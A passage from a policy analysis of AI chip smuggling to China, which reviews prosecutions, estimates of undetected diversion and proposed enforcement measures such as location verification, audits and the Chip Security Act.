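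An honest seller should have wondered why a real estate firm wanted 400 data center chips. But prosecutors say that Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, supplied the chips and was part of the conspiracy. Due diligence by the seller cannot work if the seller is one of the smugglers. Only the companies further up the supply chain could have noticed, and they would have seen an order from an American electronics firm.

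In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, worth about $390 million, went on to Malaysia. The government did not say how many chips were involved, and said it did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Because the alleged crime was the false statement itself, prosecutors did not have to prove that anything had reached China. The end-use statements had failed to stop the shipments, but they gave prosecutors a basis for the fraud charges.

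In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company that fall for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, says the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

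### Which checks gave a warning

The table compares the five cases with the most detail. "Warned" means someone made the check and it pointed to a problem. "Would have warned" means the facts were available, but there is no sign that the seller looked. These judgments rest on incomplete evidence, and several could change at trial.

| Case | Registry search | End-use statement | Purchase history | Site visit | Trade records |
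|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Unlikely to warn, if the buyer was OBON | Defeated by false documents and insiders | Warned, but insiders allegedly got the holds lifted | Defeated by insiders and replicas | Unlikely to warn, since imports fit the orders |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Would probably have warned, with a credit check | Defeated by false end users | Would probably have warned | Would probably have warned | Export filings warned agents, after a tip |
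| California, 2025 | Would have warned | Defeated by false customers | Would probably have warned | Warned a U.S. official | Export records warned investigators |
| Florida, 2025 | Would have warned an honest seller | Useless if the supplier took part | Unclear | Would have warned an honest seller | Unclear |
| Singapore, 2025 | Unclear | Defeated, but became the basis of the charges | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

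The end-use statement did not stop the shipments in any of these cases, which is unsurprising because smugglers expect to sign one. Registry searches seem much more effective, but mainly against small companies with no believable business. They would have done little against an established cloud provider, and the Super Micro case involved far more money than the other four combined.

The trade records that helped were mostly the U.S. government's own export filings, which agents could search by exporter to see a series of shipments with the same vague description. Lenovo could not have run that search, and a commercial database might not have included the shipments.

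The seller probably already had the most useful evidence about the largest orders. Super Micro knew how fast its customer was growing, and its staff had visited warehouses full of supposedly unused servers. More data would not have helped much if the people who wanted the sales could still overrule anyone with doubts.

### How the schemes came to light

BIS had already stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025, but he switched to the New York warehouses and kept shipping. On May 10, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey. They interviewed a representative of the logistics company storing the pallets, who had seen Nvidia's name on earlier shipments. The representative said the orders listed the pallets' weight and size but not their contents. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers change the labels.

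It is not clear who first contacted the agents. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". He argued that BIS should be able to pay people for such tips.

No one appears to have checked Hao Global as carefully as the smugglers checked their chips. After the government removed the chips, the smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return. They insisted on an inspection first, and sent a team with an inventory and photographs to open the boxes and compare the contents.

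Singapore's investigation also began with a tip, from an anonymous source. Export records and a December 2024 shipment helped investigators build the California case. Commerce's own monitoring led it to Megaspeed. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement of the Super Micro case how that investigation started, but BIS had sent an officer to the warehouse by December 2025.

None of these accounts credits a seller with reporting its customer. Some sellers may have done so confidentially, and Lenovo says it cooperated fully with the authorities. But judging by what is public, insiders, warehouse workers and government databases exposed more smuggling than sellers' pre-shipment questions did.

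### Why the court cases are a biased sample

The prosecutions do not show that sellers' checks nearly always fail, because when a check works, the seller refuses the order and there is usually no crime to prosecute. Suppose smugglers place 100 orders in a year, sellers stop 80 of them, and investigators uncover two of the other 20. Two cases will reach court, and the checks will have failed in both. The same number would reach court if sellers had stopped only 20 orders and investigators had uncovered two of the remaining 80.

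The cases are also a poor guide to undiscovered schemes. U.S. agents can easily search a warehouse in New Jersey, but they need another government's help to search one in Malaysia. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, noted that the chips in Gatekeeper went "directly through the U.S., where law enforcement is much more active". Smugglers who buy servers that are already abroad, pay from an ordinary-looking account and keep few written messages are less likely to be indicted in the U.S.

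Criminal cases also overrepresent deliberate fraud, because prosecutors have to prove willfulness. A seller that never asked who owned its customer might face a civil penalty or no penalty. The indictments therefore describe many replicas, false names and invented companies, but provide little evidence about ordinary carelessness, which may let through just as many chips.

Part of a smuggling network may stay hidden even after the network is discovered. Papers in the New Jersey warehouse showed that some of the goods had come from a retailer in Massachusetts, not Hsu. That retailer may have been deceived too. Grunewald believes that "quite a lot of people" with legitimate trading companies smuggle chips when they see how profitable it is, but the prosecutions cannot show how many.

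These cases also became public long after the sales began. Hsu placed his first order in October 2024, and the public learned of it 14 months later. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the indictment. Most of the sales took place before BIS published its May 2025 guidance, so they are better evidence of how sellers behaved without it than of how well it works.

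## How much diversion do the checks miss?

Smugglers had probably moved the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025, far more than prosecutors have described in court. Researchers make such estimates mostly by extrapolating from known cases and from the trade in banned chips inside China. These estimates cover only the chips that got through, so calculating the share of attempts the checks missed would also require the number of orders sellers refused, which nobody publishes.

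### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs totals for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 6,400 to 11,400 eight-chip servers at $280,000 to $500,000 each, or roughly 51,000 to 91,000 chips.

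A gap like this could arise if smugglers lie to customs when leaving Malaysia and tell the truth when entering China. They have some reason to be truthful in China because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. The weakest assumption is that the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers. Two countries' trade figures seldom match, even for legal goods. For example, if a server built in Malaysia reaches China through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

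The authorities have intercepted very little by comparison. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seizure of servers declared as electric components. The shipment was worth about 0.4 percent of the gap.

Researchers who look for individual shipments find about as little. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, partly because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records. An exporter that screens customers against the same records will miss most smugglers too.

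### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

In a broader study from April 2026, Epoch AI estimates that chips totaling 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer B200 chip counts as more than two. The central estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

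The study combines two separate estimates. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing, about 157,000 in total, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of those H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed.

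Taking the middle of both ranges brings the total down to about 190,000. Epoch AI also discounts the allegations by about 20 percent in case the reporting is wrong, which leaves roughly 150,000. The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5 million

150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

Epoch AI simulated many combinations of the uncertain inputs and estimated diversion at 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The shortcut comes close to this result, so almost all of the range comes from the detection rate, the input Epoch AI knows least about. It chose a rate of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for the rate, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

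The analogy with tax evasion can't show whether chip smuggling is easier or harder to detect. It might be easier, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also find the earlier shipments, or harder, because much of the smuggling happens outside the United States.

The second estimate starts from the number of sellers of banned chips in China. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times each found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying these ranges gives a total between just under 8,000 and 1.8 million chips. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI estimates 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

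Averaging the two estimates narrows the range, but the narrower range is fully justified only if their errors are independent. The errors are probably not independent, because some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence.

How Epoch AI's estimate compares with the court cases depends mostly on how one counts the Super Micro servers. Epoch AI's figures for the four U.S. prosecutions in its list (Super Micro, Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor) add up to about 145,000 H100-equivalents, and its central estimate is more than four times that. But the 145,000 includes all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers. If one counts only the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically say reached China, the four cases add up to around 32,000, and the central estimate is about 20 times as high.

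Later reports could move the estimate in either direction. Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If so, Epoch AI's list of cases loses more than a third of its total. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays a report by The Information, which cites two people who know Megaspeed's former chief executive. They said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and some of these chips may overlap with its own purchases. But if the figure is even roughly right, this one network moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

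### Two earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate. Its 2025 paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities of chips from resellers outside China and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large quantities directly from server makers or chipmakers, and send on only some of the chips. The weakest assumptions are about how many such cloud companies exist and how much they order, because CNAS had only a handful of reported cases.

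As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, took the CNAS figure as its starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI compared both with its own numbers, counting chips instead of computing power:

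| Year | Earlier estimate (90 percent range) | Epoch AI (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

The figures are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for estimating the market inside China. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, the other two estimates probably share some of the error. The Malaysian trade gap is a better check because it comes from different data, though it covers only one route.

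### What Nvidia has said

Caro recounts that in May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". By then several news organizations had published investigations of chip smuggling, and Singapore had charged three men over servers worth $390 million. Huang may have meant that Nvidia itself had not confirmed any diversion, which is a much narrower claim.

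By October 2026, Nvidia was instead disputing the scale of smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The Israeli security firm Lava had found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not tell where the chips physically were.

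If Epoch AI is right, smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. That is a small share for a company that sells most of the world's AI chips, but smuggled chips are a major source of computing power for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what they rent abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be almost a quarter of that.

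On December 3, 2026, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public with his earlier denials. "It was not a lie," he replied, and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But he also testified that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be doing so, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

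Huang's main defense was that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. The EAR's standard is stricter, because being aware of a high probability of diversion is enough.

Neither Huang nor Nvidia appears to have offered an estimate. Nvidia has sales data that outside researchers lack, so it could probably narrow the ranges they have estimated considerably.

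### Red flags that fit nearly everyone

A warning sign is useful if it appears much more often among smugglers than among honest buyers. The two red flags in BIS's May 2025 guidance that concern purchases before and after October 2022 hardly meet this test.

Few data centers needed advanced chips in 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, companies worldwide started buying them or bought many more. The American AI company xAI owned about as much computing power at the end of 2025 as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China. xAI was founded in 2023, so it matches the red flag for customers with no purchases before October 2022. The big cloud companies match the red flag for customers whose purchases have risen significantly.

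Suppose 95 percent of smugglers and 90 percent of honest buyers match one of these two red flags, and 2 percent of orders come from smugglers. A match would raise the chance that an order comes from a smuggler from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give much the same result.

A seller that investigated every match would have to investigate nearly all its customers. If it got used to ignoring matches, it might also ignore better signs of diversion, such as an end user whose address is a virtual office.

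### A worked example

Even a good set of checks produces mostly false alarms when smuggling is rare. In this invented example, sellers receive 10,000 orders, and smugglers placed 2 percent of them, or 200. The checks flag 80 percent of the smugglers' orders and 10 percent of the honest ones:

200 × 0.80 = 160 bad orders flagged

9,800 × 0.10 = 980 honest orders flagged

160 ÷ (160 + 980) ≈ 14 percent

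About one flagged order in seven is bad, which is seven times the rate among all orders, so the checks give sellers useful information. But a seller that refused every flagged order would turn away about six honest customers for each smuggler, and 40 bad orders would still get through.

The result gets worse if smugglers prepare clean records and some of them pass as ordinary cloud providers:

| Share of smugglers' orders flagged | Bad orders flagged | Honest orders flagged | Share of flagged orders that are bad | Bad orders missed |
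|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 160 | 980 | 1 in 7 | 40 |
| 30 percent | 60 | 980 | about 1 in 17 | 140 |
| 10 percent | 20 | 980 | 1 in 50 | 180 |

In the last row, smugglers look exactly like honest buyers, so the checks work no better than picking orders to investigate at random. The number of flagged orders falls only from 1,140 to 1,000, so a compliance department would see little change in its workload even though its checks had stopped working.

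Some alleged smugglers have had better credentials than most honest start-ups, including Nvidia Cloud Partner status, which would naturally have reassured a server maker. Megaspeed was an official partner, and so was Siam AI, which Bloomberg's reporting links to the Super Micro case. Aperia was one of the first partners in Southeast Asia. Singapore prosecutors accuse its chief executive of running a smuggling operation, and he has pleaded not guilty.

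Counting orders also overstates how well the checks work if the missed orders are larger than the flagged ones. Suppose the 160 flagged orders in the first row are for eight servers each, from shell companies with little money, and the 40 missed orders are for 250 servers each, from established cloud providers. Sellers would have stopped 80 percent of the bad orders but only 11 percent of the servers in them.

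The 2 percent is a guess, though Epoch AI's 3 percent of world computing power suggests it is not absurd. The share would also vary from place to place. If smugglers placed 20 percent of the orders from new cloud companies in one region, and the checks still caught 80 percent of those orders and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest, two of every three flagged orders would come from smugglers.

### What a seller sees, and what it loses by refusing

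In the Senate, Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain for the smuggling. Each seller normally deals only with the next buyer, so a smuggler needs to convince just one company at a time.

Sellers also don't see each other's orders. A buyer with a genuine lease for half a megawatt, enough for 49 H100 servers, could show it to five server makers and order 49 servers from each. Each order would fit the lease, but the leased power would be enough for only one of the five.

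Nvidia has less of an excuse than the others because it can see who its server makers' customers are. But even a single server maker can sometimes see enough to suspect diversion. Grunewald calculates that the Super Micro servers sold to the Thai buyer would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers have a few hundred megawatts in total. Super Micro could have worked out the servers' power needs from its own invoices. Grunewald concludes that, in most of the known cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and still received them.

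Money is one likely reason sellers don't follow goods all the way to the end user. According to Tom's Hardware, doing so would be prohibitively expensive and could drive away legitimate customers. The seller would bear those costs, while the harm from a diverted server falls mainly on other people.

To see how weak the financial incentive can be, take a flagged order for 250 servers at $280,000 each, or $70 million. Assume a profit of 10 percent, the one-in-seven chance from the example, and Epoch AI's 25 percent detection rate. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale:

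Profit from shipping: $70 million × 0.10 = $7 million

Expected penalty: $140 million × 1/7 × 0.25 = $5 million

A seller that cared only about this order would ship it, even if BIS imposed the maximum penalty every time it discovered a diversion. In practice, BIS often has no case against a seller that a smuggler deceived, so the expected penalty would be lower. The calculation leaves out prison, loss of export privileges and damage to the seller's reputation, which may matter more to a large company than any fine.

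The example also leaves out any choice besides shipping and refusing. Asking the customer a few more questions takes little effort, and most honest buyers will answer them. The decision is harder when the answers are incomplete, the buyer is in a hurry and a competitor has servers in stock. A salesperson who refuses then gives up a sure commission to prevent a crime that, going by the example, probably isn't happening.

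### Do the checks put smugglers off?

The strongest argument for the checks is that they may deter buyers from even trying, which wouldn't appear in any data. A company in Shenzhen that would have ordered 1,000 servers directly from California may give up when it learns that it needs a false end user, a data center lease and someone willing to sign for both.

Suppose smugglers would place 500 orders if sellers asked no questions. The checks deter 300 of these orders, and sellers stop 160 of the remaining 200. A researcher with perfect records of every order placed would conclude that the checks stop 80 percent of smuggling, when they actually stop 92 percent. Counting only the chips found in China would make the checks look even less effective.

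Some evidence suggests that smugglers adapt to avoid attention. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* retells a Wall Street Journal report about a Singapore broker called Brother Jiang, whose network avoids large orders to stay inconspicuous. He would have less reason to do this if sellers ignored large orders. Another broker, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order, big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled, so the inspection apparently did not stop them.

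Prices also suggest that the checks make smuggling harder. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If smuggling were easy and safe, competition between smugglers should push the price down to little more than the cost of the server and its transport. But the premium also reflects shortages and the risk of arrest, and nobody has measured how much of it is due to sellers' questions. It also funds more convincing front companies. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

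The events of 2025 suggest that limited demand, more than sellers' checks, had kept smuggling down. In April, the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July. Smugglers could hardly have expanded so quickly when demand rose if the checks had been the main obstacle. Many Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad legally until November 2026, so some of those that did not smuggle may have had no need to.

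BIS published its guidance for chip sellers in May 2025, in the middle of that surge. If the guidance discouraged smuggling, the change in H20 policy and the arrival of Blackwell chips would have obscured the drop. Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't reveal such a drop either, because Epoch divided annual totals into quarters using its own assumptions about when smuggling rose and fell.

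## What would detect diversion better?

BIS wants sellers to do most of their checking before a sale, through desk research on the buyer. A seller can't learn this way where its servers are three months later, what its competitors have sold to the same buyer, or what workers at the buyer's warehouse have noticed. Each of the main proposals for catching more diversion would supply part of that information. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing one of them, the Chip Security Act.

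### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Because the message has to go out and come back, each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

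greatest possible distance = delay in milliseconds × 100 kilometers

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the servers should be in Johor, just across the border. If a chip replies in 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometers from the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least:

2,600 ÷ 100 = 26 milliseconds

A cautious checker would allow for radio links, which carry signals about 50% faster than fiber, but even then the reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

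A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Leaving a small computer in Johor to forward messages to the chip in Shenzhen would not help, because the messages would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. To fake the chip's location, the smuggler would need to extract its secret key and put it in a device in Johor.

A slow reply proves much less. On a congested network, a chip in Johor might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which means it could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometers of the landmark, including Shenzhen. The landmarks therefore have to be near the data centers. The method is also coarse: former engineer Tim Fist expects it to identify the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot, but even that could fail near a border. A 3-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out southern China, because the border is less than 200 kilometers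 away.

Smugglers could also keep their chips off the internet. The landmark then couldn't locate the chips, but the seller would know which ones weren't replying. If honest data centers nearly always reply, 2,000 chips from one order that don't are a far better lead than a red flag that fits most customers. A missing reply means little, though, if replying is optional. The method also can't detect remote access, since a chip in Johor replies on time whoever is renting it.

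Some evidence suggests that the technique works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, points to working prototypes on H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips. But Alphabet controls its data centers and wants the system to work, so its experience is little evidence of how well the method would work against a buyer trying to cheat.

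### Nvidia's optional tool

Nvidia has already built much of what location verification requires. In December 2025 it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The service is now generally available, and it inventories a customer's chips and checks their integrity cryptographically.

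Customers choose whether to install Nvidia's location tool, and a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia could make the tool more useful by requiring large cloud customers to install it as a condition of sale.

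The industry has been more doubtful in public than Nvidia reportedly was in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both statements can be true, because software that works in a demonstration may still fail on millions of chips in data centers with strict firewalls.

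### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version of that bill included the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

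*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a version of the Act for the defense bill in June, though the negotiators may have changed the wording since. This version would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. Location checks by response time would count, as would periodic on-site audits or periodic statements from a U.S. company, or another organization the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Act might therefore lead to more audits in Malaysia without making any chip report its location.

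Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the sponsors' original version of the bill allowed 180 days instead of a year. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the Secretary would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

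Huizenga's amendment does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to chips or a remote kill switch. It also does not direct the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, which leaves a gap for smugglers like Alan Hao Hsu in the Gatekeeper case, who told Lenovo that his first order was for an American end user. The chips in such an order would still reply after they left the country if Nvidia put the same software on every chip and made it hard to remove, but not if it added the software only to declared exports.

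### Audits with a random sample

An audit after delivery can show whether the servers are still there, which no document from before the sale can do. An auditor can avoid being fooled by replicas and swapped labels, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, by choosing servers at random, asking staff to switch them on, and checking the secret key inside each chip instead of the label on the server.

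The auditor can usually detect a large diversion by testing a sample of the servers. Suppose a buyer has secretly sent 25 of its 250 servers to China, and the auditor tests 20 of the 250 positions on the inventory. The audit has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one server missing. If the buyer has sent only two servers, the chance falls to about 15 percent. Missing many small diversions is a reasonable trade-off when the aim is to stop a Chinese company from assembling thousands of chips.

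The buyer must not know the audit date far in advance. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the Act refers to "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The Super Micro allegations support him, since the smugglers allegedly had time to organize a shuttle bus for the people setting up the replicas. The auditor should also be independent of the sales staff and the buyer. A random sample would have made no difference in the earlier audit, because a "friendly" employee carried it out.

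Audits are inexpensive compared with a large order. If one visit costs $50,000, which is only a guess, quarterly visits for five years would cost $1 million. That is 1.4 percent of the $70 million that 250 servers might cost. For a university with a single server, the audits would cost more than the machine, so location software or a signed statement would make more sense.

### A register of owners

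Servers change hands after the first sale, and the seller may never hear about it. Huizenga's amendment would let the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and require companies along the supply chain to provide the information. Rehman argues that the amendment should require the Secretary to keep this record, not just allow it.

With a register, BIS could catch the buyer from the earlier example, who shows the same lease to five server makers, because the register would list 245 servers at a site with power for 49. Investigators who found a smuggled chip in China could also look up its last registered owner instead of tracing every resale from Nvidia's first customer.

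The register would rely on companies to report accurately, but a smuggler who planned to send servers to China would not register the transfer. Someone would therefore have to compare the entries with audits or replies from the chips. The starting figures may also be wrong, since Nvidia gave U.S. officials a count of Megaspeed's chips that was 50,000 too low.

### Government inspectors in Southeast Asia

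Government inspectors don't earn commission on sales, and they can combine a site visit, which BIS calls an end-use check, with intelligence or another company's records. An end-use check exposed a false customer in the California case, but smugglers allegedly prepared replicas for the check in the Super Micro case. The checks also depend on the host country's cooperation, since U.S. officials have no right to search a warehouse in Malaysia.

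The more basic problem is that BIS has so few inspectors. CNAS reported in 2025 that it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have added others since, but it also has five more countries' license applications to process. Congress gave the whole agency about $235 million for fiscal 2026, for every kind of dual-use export worldwide. By comparison, four smuggling cases alone add up to about $974 million, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

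The Chip Security Act would do little about this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time-equivalent employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each and a total of $12 million through 2031. Congress would still have to provide the money. The estimate covers writing the rules, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but does not mention foreign inspections. The office also assumes that the Act would expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties.

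Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) similarly criticizes the November rule because BIS did not explain how much diversion it expected new licenses to prevent compared with better enforcement of the old rules. If BIS published how many end-use checks it carries out in each country and how many fail, outsiders could at least judge whether inspectors were finding problems.

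### Paying informants

Big smuggling operations need many people. The second Super Micro audit allegedly involved plans for about 100 workers, any of whom could have told BIS more than a seller could have learned from registry searches. Tips have already helped start the investigation in Singapore and expose the chips in the New Jersey warehouse, though there is no sign that the government offered either informant money.

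Large rewards could persuade well-paid engineers to risk their careers by reporting export violations. In larger cases, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of what it collects, and its program has paid out more than $2 billion. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would set up a similar program at BIS. At the SEC's rates, an informant in the Cadence case could have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million from the $95 million that Cadence paid BIS.

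Such rewards would work less well against shell companies, because if the smugglers have fled and their company has no assets, BIS collects nothing and the informant gets no share. A warehouse worker in Thailand would probably respond better to a fixed reward that BIS paid soon after finding the chips. BIS would also receive false and malicious tips, and would need staff to investigate them.

### Searching across companies

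BIS can already search U.S. export filings, but much of the trade in AI servers takes place between foreign companies. A shared database of sales and customs records could combine the orders that Nvidia, server makers and distributors now see separately. BIS could then check how many advanced chips all sellers had delivered to one address, or which buyers had grown sixteenfold in a year.

The closest trial was in 2024, when BIS gave four chipmakers customs data on Russia's suppliers, and all four found risky parties in their distribution chains. The exercise was small, involved cheap chips, and sent data from BIS to the companies rather than the other way round, but it showed that customs data and company records are more useful together.

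The store would need to hold more than company names, since Shuwei Shao allegedly hid Megaspeed's orders behind other companies. BIS would have a better chance of detecting diversion if it could also match delivery addresses, bank accounts, directors and serial numbers. These records would be extremely sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out who was buying what and at what price. One safeguard would be to let only BIS search the full data and have it send a seller just a warning about a particular customer.

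FinCEN, the U.S. Treasury's financial crimes unit, can look for suspects across many banks without collecting all the banks' records in a central database. It sends banks the suspects' names, and the banks must search their own records and report any matches, usually within two weeks. BIS could send server makers similar requests. That would be cheaper and more private than a central database, but BIS would have to know whom to ask about.

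### What banks have to report

U.S. banks have more explicit duties than chip sellers. When a company opens an account, the bank must generally identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person who controls it. If the bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime, it must normally report this to FinCEN within 30 days. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from being sued over it.

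A chip seller that drops a sale over an unresolved red flag generally doesn't have to tell anyone, and the buyer can try another seller.

The results in banking are mixed. U.S. banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could examine closely. A bank risks a penalty for failing to report a criminal but not for filing a useless report, so it has an incentive to file too many. The market for AI servers is much smaller. In the earlier invented example, sellers flagged 1,140 of 10,000 orders. If they reported them all, investigators would receive about 22 reports a week, which a modest team could read.

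Congress has considered weaker versions of such a duty. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The March committee version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, went further. It would have required companies to tell BIS whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under Huizenga's June amendment, the final rule only "may include" this requirement.

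### A report about Megaspeed

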